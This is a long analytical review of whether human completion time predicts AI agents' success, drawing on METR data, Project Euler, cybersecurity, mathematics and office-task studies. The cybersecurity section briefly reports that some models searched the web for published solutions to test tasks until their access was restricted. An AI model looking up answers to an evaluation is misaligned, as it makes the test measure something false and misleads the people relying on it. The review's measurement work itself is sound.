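Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, explains that a Weibull fit with k below 1 appears when tasks differ in difficulty and each task has a constant hazard, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025. Such a fit therefore doesn't show that any agent's risk of failure falls as it works.

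Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with the agent having a half-life of eight hours on them, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent succeeds at 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Its hourly chance of failure is constant on every task, but a single survival curve drawn through these figures would show it falling from 42% in the first hour to 23% in the second and about 8% per hour after the fourth. The apparent fall occurs because nearly all the successes at four hours and beyond are on easy tasks, where the hourly chance of failure is low.

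Zhao proves that any logistic success curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from either a mixture of constant hazards or tasks whose hazards rise. Most of METR's fitted curves meet this condition, so even measuring the curve perfectly would not show whether agents' hazards fall, rise or stay the same within a task.

### What repeated runs add

METR now launches six runs of each task. GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near that length, and always passed or always failed the rest. If it had a 50% chance of passing each of these tasks on every run, all six runs would agree on only 3% of them.

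The same pattern holds across METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of AI-task pairs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent and human time alone set the chance of success, this would happen in about 60% of pairs. The 60% is high because many tasks are much longer or shorter than an AI's horizon, where the curve predicts near-certain failure or success.

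Near a model's horizon, then, success depends much more on the task than on luck in a given run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent with 60% accuracy is much easier to manage if it always succeeds on the same tasks than if it succeeds unpredictably on all of them. However, agreement between runs doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model with a 95% chance of passing a task will pass six runs out of six 74% of the time, and random errors could also make a model fail every run of a task if the task has a very high hazard.

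A sharper test uses the probability that two runs of the same task both succeed. If every task has its own constant hazard, this probability equals the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. In the example above, two runs both succeed on 36% of two-hour tasks, the same as the success rate of one run on four-hour tasks. Two successes are more likely than this if the hazard rises within tasks, and less likely if it falls.

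Zhao cites an analysis that did this with four runs. The task length at which all four succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. The two lengths would be the same if models either always or never solved each task. The factor would be 4 under mixed constant hazards, and nearly 7 at a slope of 0.6 if all tasks of a given length were equally hard. Models' results are therefore more all-or-nothing than mixed constant hazards imply. The observed factor corresponds to a k of about 1.6. With that k, a model that passed a one-hour task 90% of the time would pass a two-hour task of the same kind about 73% of the time, compared with 81% under a constant hazard.

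Zhao's own reanalysis weakly supports the same conclusion. For METR's newer suite, the 95% interval excluded a constant or falling hazard for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. No version of the main analysis clearly showed a falling hazard.

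### The same steps inside a longer task

Even a reliable estimate of k above 1 wouldn't show whether length itself causes failure. An agent could become more likely to fail as it works, or longer tasks could be harder from the first minute. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because they include only whether each run passed at the end.

Zhao tested this with a task that can be cut at any point. The prompt contains a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies its current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. A 24-step task is the first half of a 48-step task, and a program can check every step.

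In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open model run with reasoning switched on, made 800 attempts at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of attempts at the short task and 72% of attempts at the long one. In three further comparisons, the same model's accuracy dropped by 10 to 14 percentage points. For a second model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps cut accuracy on the first 48 by about 32 points.

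Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a separate task with the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to roughly the level of a short task. So length itself can cause failure, even before the model has made any mistakes. But looking up numbers in lists is very different from an eight-hour software project, and nobody knows whether the early parts of METR's longer tasks are harder.

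The R-Horizon experiments, which chain mathematics problems together, suggest that RLVR can reduce this penalty. Before training on chains, the model solved only 12% of chains of eight, although its accuracy on single problems predicted 59% if the chance of failure per problem were constant. After RLVR on chains of four, it solved 51% of chains of eight, compared with a predicted 64%. Training had removed most of the extra failures due to length, leaving mainly those expected from a constant failure rate per problem.

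### Five reasons for failure on long tasks

There are at least five more specific explanations behind the two broad ones. Long tasks may need more judgment or more specialised expertise, or give random errors more chances to accumulate. They may also differ too much from the model's training, or require the model to manage its time and computing power.

Judgment matters because long tasks are usually less well defined. A day-long software project involves design choices that are hard to score, whereas a database query has a right answer. More RLVR on long tasks should improve those choices only when bad ones eventually make the program fail its check, as when a clumsy design breaks a later feature. Otherwise, it would widen the gap between work that can be checked automatically and work that can't. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole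 rather than by an algorithm. That supports the view that judgment matters in real work, but it explains less about METR's success curves, because all of METR's tasks are scored automatically.

A model that lacks the expertise for a task would fail it on every run. METR excludes long tasks that people could split into independent short ones, so the longest tasks left in its suite may require unusual skills in cryptography or machine learning. If missing expertise explains the failures, RLVR should improve results field by field, with tasks going from nearly always failed to nearly always passed, whatever their length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on cybersecurity contests fit this account. But leading models already know a great deal about the fields METR tests, so missing knowledge is probably not the main reason they fail. Poor judgment could equally explain the tasks they always fail.

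If random errors are the main cause, more RLVR should lengthen the horizon by making each step more reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from about 69 to about 690. The slope would stay the same unless models also learned to repair their errors, in which case it would flatten.

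Agents have much room to improve at recovering from errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) found errors in 84% of agents' attempts on its benchmarks and complete recovery in only 14%. Longer training examples may help. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained on examples up to four times as long passed 80% of runs on five tasks, up from 50%, and more of their successes involved repairing an error. However, five tasks are very few, and the experiment varied the length of examples rather than scaling up RLVR.

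Random errors can't fully explain why scores fall as human time increases, because the decline differs so much between kinds of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks with estimated human times from under five minutes to over two hours. They scored each attempt by the weighted share of subtasks completed. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, possibly because document tasks that take people hours don't always take an agent many more steps. Khanal and colleagues estimated agents' steps separately from human time because a pilot study had shown that the two can diverge.

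Models trained mostly on short tasks could also struggle on long ones because they rarely saw such situations in training, and earlier mistakes may then make further mistakes more likely. Of the five explanations, this one has the most direct experimental support, and it most clearly predicts that RLVR on long tasks would flatten the success curve. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-action workflows failed on longer workflows, while models trained on sixteen-action workflows completed the longer ones at a high rate. That training used worked examples, but the R-Horizon results show a similar benefit from RLVR.

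Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect of earlier mistakes on later accuracy. On each turn, a model had to look up a word's number in a dictionary and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters.

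Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have this weakness, even when every answer in the history was wrong. RLVR may have trained them to produce a correct result instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. Another possible explanation is that these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn is closer to a fresh start, and removing the history helped ordinary models too. Zhao's models could also reason, but they still did worse on the same steps in longer tasks, so being unaffected by past mistakes doesn't remove the whole effect of length.

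Managing time and computing power is the least tested of the five. An eight-hour machine learning problem requires a model to decide which experiments are worth running and when to abandon a failing approach, while a five-minute script doesn't. RLVR on long tasks should teach this if attempts that waste their budget fail, but not if the budget is so large that they can still succeed. Ord notes that METR's tasks have loose resource limits, so poor budgeting may matter less there than in ordinary work.

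*BAGEN* (2026) asked agents at every turn how much more of their budget they would need, and found that estimating this is a separate skill from doing the task well. An agent could therefore get better at long tasks without getting much better at planning them. *Timely Machine* (2026) argues for building awareness of time into the model itself, because when a model has to wait for tools, the number of tokens it writes no longer tracks the time it spends. According to *AgentTime* (2026), *Timely Machine* used time limits of only seconds and rewarded models for using all of the time, which is rather different from learning when to give up on an approach after three hours.

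## Mathematics, coding and other benchmarks graded by program

Mathematics contests, programming contests and security puzzles are well suited to RLVR because a program can check the answers within seconds. If this training were making human time useless as a measure of difficulty, the effect should appear first on these tasks. But models' success on them generally still falls as human time rises, and in the best data it falls more steeply than on METR's own tasks. The relation is weaker on benchmarks where the best models already answer almost every question correctly. Human time cannot measure the difficulty of open research problems, because no human completion time exists for them.

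### METR's comparison across domains

In its July 2025 comparison of time horizons, METR took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long their questions take people, and fitted success curves to scores others had published. It corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Some benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate the curve's slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for those.

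Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests, programming contests and software tasks were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were much shorter, and the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double. A model's horizon therefore depends on the kind of task. Human time could still measure difficulty well within each kind, which depends on how steeply success rates fall as tasks take humans longer.

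The slopes were steep on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems from sites such as LeetCode. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways besides length. For example, a hard problem may need an unusual algorithm that takes a person a long time to find and that a weaker model never finds.

METR's human times for the AIME, a three-hour American mathematics exam with 15 questions, also mix length with difficulty. METR had no timings for individual questions, so it assumed that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest, which works out at about 5 minutes for the first question and 24 for the last. It then divided these times by a strong student's success rate, which falls from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. This raises the last question's time to about four hours. Most of the range in "human time" therefore comes from how often people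 fail. The AIME results are good evidence that questions people find hard are also hard for models, but weaker evidence about the effect of length.

METR also checked whether slopes changed as models got better. On LiveCodeBench and a mock AIME, the slopes were about the same for weak and strong models. The LiveCodeBench results run from Claude 3 Haiku, which came out before RLVR was widespread, to o4-mini, which was trained heavily with it. Contest programming is almost ideal for RLVR, so this is fairly direct evidence that the training had not flattened the curve by mid-2025.

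On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, human time seemed to predict the failures of GPT-4 Turbo well but those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. RLVR could produce that pattern, but so could saturation, where most of the questions a model still fails are faulty. Suppose a model would get 99% of short questions and 93% of long ones right, but the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions at each length. Its measured scores would be about 89% and 84%, and the difference in log-odds would shrink from 2.0 to about 0.5, because most of the recorded failures would come from the answer key and have nothing to do with length. METR hasn't confirmed this explanation and listed an analysis of faulty questions as future work. Saturation still seems more likely than RLVR to be the cause, because human time still predicted failures on the two contest benchmarks.

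### Why an hour of video is barely harder than a minute

Video-MME consists of questions about videos up to an hour long. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. The slope is roughly 0.15, and extending the trend would put the model's 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video. On LongVideoBench, by contrast, models usually did slightly worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

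However, the length of a video is a poor guide to how long a person needs to answer a question about it. Someone who can skip through an hour-long film may find the answer in two minutes.

METR also tested whether long videos are easy because most of the footage is irrelevant. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed for each answer. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. On METR's own tasks, success falls by about 7 points with each doubling of human completion time.

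METR's explanation is that longer videos don't require more steps. The model might have to compare two scenes, which is much the same task whether they are a minute or an hour apart. Longer software tasks usually do require more steps, each of which can go wrong. METR found no timings of people answering these video questions, so the result is evidence against video length as a measure of difficulty but doesn't test human completion time.

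### Project Euler

Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems, each with a single number as its answer. Solving one usually takes both a mathematical idea and a computer program. The site records how long after publication each registered user submits the correct number, so it has real but imperfect data on human completion times.

In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) matched these times with results from MathArena, a project that tests AI models on recent mathematics problems. The data cover 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026 and 3,840 attempts by 26 model configurations. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, sometimes inside software that lets it retry or divide up the problem. They analysed 25 configurations, leaving out one that had attempted only problems the ordinary models couldn't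 solve.

Models failed more often on tasks that took humans longer. The table gives the fitted horizons for some of the models without extra software, and slopes calculated from the gap between each pair of horizons.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 minutes | 22 minutes | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | 14 minutes | 34 minutes | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 21 minutes | 41 minutes | 1.4 |
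| GPT-5.2 | 44 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 hour 21 minutes | 4 hours 17 minutes | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 hour 16 minutes | 3 hours 23 minutes | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 hour 18 minutes | 2 hours 34 minutes | 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14 minutes | 22 minutes | 2.0 |

All 17 models without extra software have slopes of at least 0.8, and the median is 1.3. At the median slope, a model that solves half of all half-hour problems would solve 7% of two-hour problems. At a slope of 0.6, which is typical of METR's suite, it would solve 23%. All of these models came out after RLVR had become widespread, and a program can grade each answer just by comparing two numbers. RLVR therefore hasn't made human time irrelevant on these problems.

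The steep slopes don't show that RLVR strengthened the relation either. Project Euler problems are all of one kind, which tends to make a curve steeper, as it probably did for the chained problems. There are also no models from before RLVR to compare with.

OpenAI's latest model in the table has the shallowest slope, which could be an early sign of flattening. But the evidence is weak because only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the strongest models' horizons, and the models attempted different sets of problems.

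Holmes and Schmitt caution that some of the fastest solvers may have used AI, which would make the human times less reliable. It could also make the result partly circular, because problems that are easy for AI would then have short "human" times, and the curves would come out too steep.

### Which people set the human time

Holmes and Schmitt defined a problem's human time as the geometric mean of its five fastest recorded solutions. Project Euler's clock starts when a problem appears, so recorded times include any delay before a user begins. The fastest users probably started straight away, but they are also exceptionally good, and they are the fastest of an unknown number who tried. METR's contractors were skilled newcomers, so an hour on Project Euler is not comparable to an hour on METR's suite.

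The choice of five matters a great deal, as this table of 50% horizons for the three strongest models shows.

| Solvers averaged per problem | Typical human time | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 1 | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Fastest 5 | 26 minutes | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Fastest 10 | 37 minutes | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
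| Fastest 20 | 1 hour 3 minutes | 17.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 3 hours 15 minutes | 107 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

GPT-5.4's horizon grows fortyfold from the first row to the last, although its answers are the same throughout, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap ranks. Success falls as human time increases, and this pattern is more robust. With the fastest 50 solvers, the three implied slopes are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.9, so human time still separates easy problems from hard ones even when the number of hours means very little.

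People can also submit as many guesses as they like, while an ordinary model gets one final answer per attempt. Some of the extra software removes this disadvantage by giving the model feedback on whether its answer was right. GPT-5's horizon rose from 34 minutes to 1 hour 26 minutes with one such system, though this wasn't a controlled comparison.

### Tokens as a measure of difficulty

Human time could be replaced by something that comes directly from the model, such as the number of tokens it needs. The Project Euler data show how the two are related. At a workshop in 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that AI systems search for proofs less efficiently than mathematicians do, so their effort should grow faster than people's as problems get harder. Holmes and Schmitt tested a version of this with the equation

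machine effort = a × (human time)^b

where machine effort is the total number of tokens across all attempts at a problem, divided by the number of successes. Gowers's idea predicts that b is above 1. It was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long cost only 4.4 times as many tokens. The five exceptions all involved extra software, and one of those fits used just four problems.

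This is weaker support for efficient search than it looks, because the calculation includes only problems that a model solved in at least half its attempts, which leaves out those with enormous costs per success. When Holmes and Schmitt lowered the cut-off to a quarter, GPT-5.4's exponent rose to 0.75, still below 1, but no cut-off can include problems the model never solved. They also suggest that models may use many tokens double-checking easy answers, which would make the cost seem to grow slowly. Part of a person's time also goes on writing and debugging code, which models do quickly.

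Psychologists and computer scientists have made similar comparisons on much shorter tasks. De Varda and colleagues found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between people's average response times and the length of models' reasoning on seven kinds of reasoning problem. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, extended the comparison to a task with no correct answer. He asked 1,854 people and six models which of two social media posts was the worse violation of a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning.

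For individual decisions, the correlation between human time and reasoning length was only 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all pairs of posts with the same combination of slurs, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging removes a lot of noise, because one person may be distracted or slow. It also removes differences between individual pairs of posts, so the higher correlations apply only to types of decision.

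Longer questions also take more time to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length had a correlation of 0.67 with response time, so the researchers removed its effect before comparing people with models. The relation between human and model effort remained clear for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the reasoning budget of two GPT-OSS models didn't change how closely their effort matched people's.

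These results do not show that reasoning length predicts success. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Across a set of visual puzzles, models' reasoning length correlated with human time at 0.16 to 0.30. But within the same puzzle, people took longer when they succeeded, while models reasoned at greater length when they failed. People sometimes gave up early, and the models tended to keep writing. Results on another task, relational reasoning, were less consistent. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models rather than repeated attempts by the same model.

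The same is true of Project Euler, where the median failed attempt uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. A high token count can therefore mean that a problem takes many steps or that the model isn't making progress. Human completion time doesn't have this ambiguity, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

### Cybersecurity

A program can grade capture-the-flag problems, the kind of security task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept failing, as easily as Project Euler problems. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five collections, ranging from one-line commands to contest problems that took the first successful team 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of their horizon on software tasks.

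Programs can grade both the contests and METR's tasks, so gradability can't explain the gap. Some of the gap probably comes from the human times. For the hardest problems, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each one, and estimated most of the other times with help from an AI model. Elite teams are much faster than METR's contractors. Peters also suggests that attacks are more brittle than ordinary programming, because one wrong step can ruin an attempt without producing a useful error message.

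Human completion time did predict success. Peters reports a pseudo-R² of 0.25 to 0.40 for the models' curves, which he considers good fits. Pseudo-R² measures how much better a curve fits than a constant success rate would. But each model attempted each task only once, with at most 25 tool uses on the harder contests, and few tasks took humans more than ten minutes. Some models also searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their access.

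A later study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, with ten professional security experts, found much longer horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours when limited to two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is a quarter of METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, so the gap between security and software had narrowed, although the two studies used different limits and timed different people.

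The most striking results on long tasks are in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its test suite includes six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt under that limit, and all six once AISI removed it.

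The slope is almost impossible to estimate from such results. If a model never fails a long task, its few failures are all on shorter ones, and a fitted curve may be flat or even rise with task length. A model with a normal slope and a horizon of several weeks would also pass all six. AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate horizons.

AISI calls horizons inexact predictors because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. It doesn't publish slopes, or success rates for each range of task lengths. Those rates would show whether recent models do worse on some range of short tasks than on the longest ones. Even with those rates, six tasks are far too few to establish a reversal, and AISI timed few people on them.

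### Problems nobody has solved

In June 2026, Holmes and Schmitt asked why models that did so well on Project Euler contributed so little to research mathematics. That question is now out of date. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presents new results on ten long-standing problems, found with about $2,000 worth of tokens. In October, OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 more, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model.

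*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the October results. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs accompany 42% in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000.

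Open problems have no human completion time, because no human has completed them. If a mathematician works on one for 200 hours and gives up, we know only that it would take that person more than 200 hours. Statisticians call such a time censored. For most open problems even this lower limit is unknown, since nobody records the hours. A problem's age is no substitute, because hundreds of specialists may have tried to solve one 40-year-old problem while another has had only a few afternoons of attention.

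Converting the success rate into a time horizon requires an estimate of how long the problems take humans. The model made progress on 9.3% of the problems. With a slope of 0.6, which is a guess, its 50% horizon would be about a fourteenth of the typical human time. That is 7 hours if a typical problem would take a specialist 100 hours, and about 720 hours if it would take 10,000. Counting only full solutions lowers the success rate to about 6% and the horizon to a twenty-fifth of the human time. The horizon therefore depends almost entirely on the guess about human time.

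The 9.3% rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI earlier announced a rate of 45%. The 9.3% figure isn't a pass rate in METR's sense either, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many attempts the model made at each problem. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) objects that without details of the procedure and training, outsiders can't tell whether the ability extends beyond subjects where a program can check the work. For the same reason, they can't tell how much of the success is due to RLVR. Willison (2026) pointed out that the summer results lacked even a count of failures.

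The October results show that a model can complete a task that no one who tried it could. Trying many candidates can't explain most of these results, because only 21% are counterexamples, which a model might find that way, and most of the rest are general proofs.

They are also weak evidence that human effort is a poor guide to difficulty at this extreme. Leech and colleagues report that the solved problems include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. If OpenAI's 4,000 problems included all 500, the model solved 18% of them and about 8% of the others. If OpenAI included fewer of the 500, the difference is larger. Important problems have presumably had more human attention, so the model seems to have done better on problems that people had worked on more. But importance isn't a measure of human time, and OpenAI may have used more computing power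 on famous problems.

A better test would use all 4,000 problems, including those the model failed to solve. Specialists who hadn't seen the results could estimate how much serious work each problem had already received, and researchers could check whether the model's success rate falls as that amount rises. Researchers could also give models problems that mathematicians have just solved but not yet published, if the mathematicians recorded their hours. This would provide actual human times, but only for problems that people managed to solve.

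## Computer use, office work and research: where human time predicts less

A program can check the answer to a contest problem, but not whether a care plan is sensible or a client will accept a proposal. Developers have therefore had much less opportunity to use RLVR on most office work. If human time predicts success poorly within that work, the cause is probably something other than RLVR. RLVR is a more likely cause if models do much worse on that work than on checkable tasks that take people equally long.

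### Written work judged by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 turned each task into scenarios of about 150 words containing all the information needed. The 41 models tested, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of up to 700 words.

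People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to each scenario, without knowing that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would view it. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements with no further editing, an 8 means it matches an average worker's answer, and a 9 means it is better than that. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or above as success. The raters also estimated how long each scenario would take a person, and the median estimate was 2 hours 45 minutes.

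Across 60,845 ratings, the models succeeded 60% of the time. The log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in human time, or 0.08 per doubling. The table compares the fitted curve with one that has the same success rate at the median task length but the slope typical of METR's tasks, 0.6 per doubling.

| Human time | Success on office tasks | Success if the slope were 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
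| 15 minutes | 67% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 78% |
| 2 hours 45 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 38% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 13% |

A time horizon is almost meaningless at this slope, which is a third of METR's cut-off of 0.25. The curve for office tasks gives a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 100 hours and an 80% success rate on tasks that take them about two and a half seconds.

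The flat curve also makes progress look dramatic when measured by time horizon. Leading models' horizons on these tasks doubled every 2.7 months, but their failure rate would take more than two years to halve. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

Mertens and colleagues put METR's slope at 1.08 per tenfold increase in human time, four times the slope they found for office work. The real gap is probably larger, because their METR figure pools all the models into one curve, and mixing GPT-2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet flattens it. Their figure is equivalent to 0.33 per doubling, compared with about 0.6 for a typical single model. Pooling flattens the office curve much less. When they fitted each model separately and grouped the plots by provider, every developer's curves were much flatter than METR's, even the steepest.

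### The curve was flat before RLVR

Older models' curves are about as flat as newer models', whereas they should be steeper if RLVR had caused the flatness. The slope per tenfold increase is 0.27 for models from 2023 and 2024 and 0.28 for models from 2025. Given the uncertainty in the difference, newer models' curves could be about a fifth flatter, but not much more.

In a separate, less precise test on the leading models alone, the slope shrank by an estimated 0.027 a year, with a standard error of 0.031, which is compatible with no change. Release date is only a rough stand-in for RLVR, since some developers adopted it later than others. But RLVR can't explain why models from 2023 already had a nearly flat curve.

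Model size affected the slope more than model age did. Models with more than 100 billion parameters had a slope of 0.32, compared with 0.23 for smaller ones, because their advantage was greatest on short tasks. This pattern is the opposite of R-Horizon's finding that larger models lose less accuracy on long chains of problems.

The slope also differs by occupation. Success fell clearly as human time rose in 11 of the 22 job families, and the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the rest. The table shows five of the 22 families, with slopes given per doubling of human time.

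| Job family | Success rate | Average human time | Slope per doubling | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
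| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | −0.02 | −0.14 to 0.10 |

The legal figure is too uncertain to show that length doesn't affect success on legal tasks. The healthcare curve is flatter than average, and its figure is precise enough to support that conclusion. Some of the overall slope comes from differences between occupations, because occupations with longer tasks tend to have lower success rates. Comparing tasks within the same occupation reduces the slope to about 0.05.

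Computer and mathematical jobs are the closest to METR's suite, yet their slope is about the same as the survey's average, so subject matter can't explain most of the gap with METR. Differences in how the two studies present, time and grade tasks probably matter more.

### What flattens the office curve

Mertens and colleagues argue that errors in the human times can't account for the gap, even though each time is a single worker's guess. They took the recorded times as correct, simulated results with METR's slope, and added random error to the times. The slope fell to the level they had observed only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

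That test is too lenient on the survey, because the recorded times already include whatever errors the workers made. The times run from half an hour at the 10th percentile to 25 hours at the 90th, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 doublings. If that spread includes the errors, then by the usual attenuation formula a median error of a factor of 2.4 would be enough to reduce 1.08 to 0.27. METR's researchers were typically off by a factor of about two when they estimated task lengths.

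If the errors were as large as METR's, the true office slope would be about 0.15 per doubling, nearly twice the published figure but still far below 0.6. For measurement error to explain the whole gap with the pooled METR figure, real task lengths would have to vary only sevenfold between the 10th and 90th percentiles, rather than fiftyfold. So measurement error probably explains a substantial part of the gap, but not all of it.

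The scenarios also include the results of some of the work that makes a task long for people. An engineer might spend most of a 20-hour assignment taking measurements and consulting colleagues. The model gets the results in a paragraph and writes a page in reply, so a longer assignment adds little to the model's work. Questions about long videos have a similar problem, because more footage doesn't necessarily mean more steps.

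Mertens and colleagues give a simple theory of this. Suppose a task that takes people time T requires the model to get N critical steps right in a row, with

N = N₀ · T^γ

where γ is how quickly the number of steps grows with human time. The model makes a fatal mistake after some number of steps, which varies from attempt to attempt. If the logarithm of that number follows a logistic distribution with spread σ, the slope of the success curve per tenfold increase in time is γ/σ. A flat curve therefore means either that longer tasks need few extra steps or that the model's endurance varies enormously.

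The second possibility isn't believable here. If the number of steps grew in proportion to human time (γ = 1), σ would have to be 3.7, and the number of steps a model could complete would routinely vary by a factor of millions. It is much more likely that a 40-hour scenario in this survey doesn't take a model many more steps than a one-hour scenario.

Inconsistent raters could flatten the curve further. Suppose workers misjudged a fifth of answers at every task length. A true fall in success from 78% on 15-minute tasks to 55% on 40-hour tasks would then appear as 67% to 53%, close to what the survey found, and the true slope would be nearly twice the measured one. Mertens and colleagues think noise in the ratings is unlikely to matter much. But human time explains very little of the variation in individual verdicts, with a pseudo-R² of 0.005, compared with 0.25 to 0.40 for Peters's cybersecurity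 curves.

### Computer use

Computer use is a better test of task length because agents have to do the whole job. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks that agents complete by operating a desktop computer. To submit an expense claim through an old web portal, for example, an agent has to follow a PDF tutorial, read amounts off receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and respond to a new email that arrives partway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

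The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model scores 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where the typical task takes a person about two minutes. The difference amounts to a slope of 0.53 per doubling of human time, close to the 0.6 on METR's suite. The two benchmarks differ in more than task length, since the designers of the newer one also included hidden information and changing circumstances. Still, the slope is much steeper than for written office work, where the curve is flat.

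A line through those two points puts Opus 4.8's horizon for computer use at about 17 minutes. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had a software horizon of about 12 hours, some 40 times longer. The gap was already this large in 2025, when METR found that software horizons were 40 to 100 times longer than those for visual computer use. Even so, success within computer use still falls as tasks get longer.

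*OSWORLD 2.0* nevertheless argues that progress on time horizons carries over only partly to computer use, because agents often fail at tasks people find easy. Of the tasks easiest for people, 44.4% are hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those at the middle level of human difficulty and 76.3% of those at the top.

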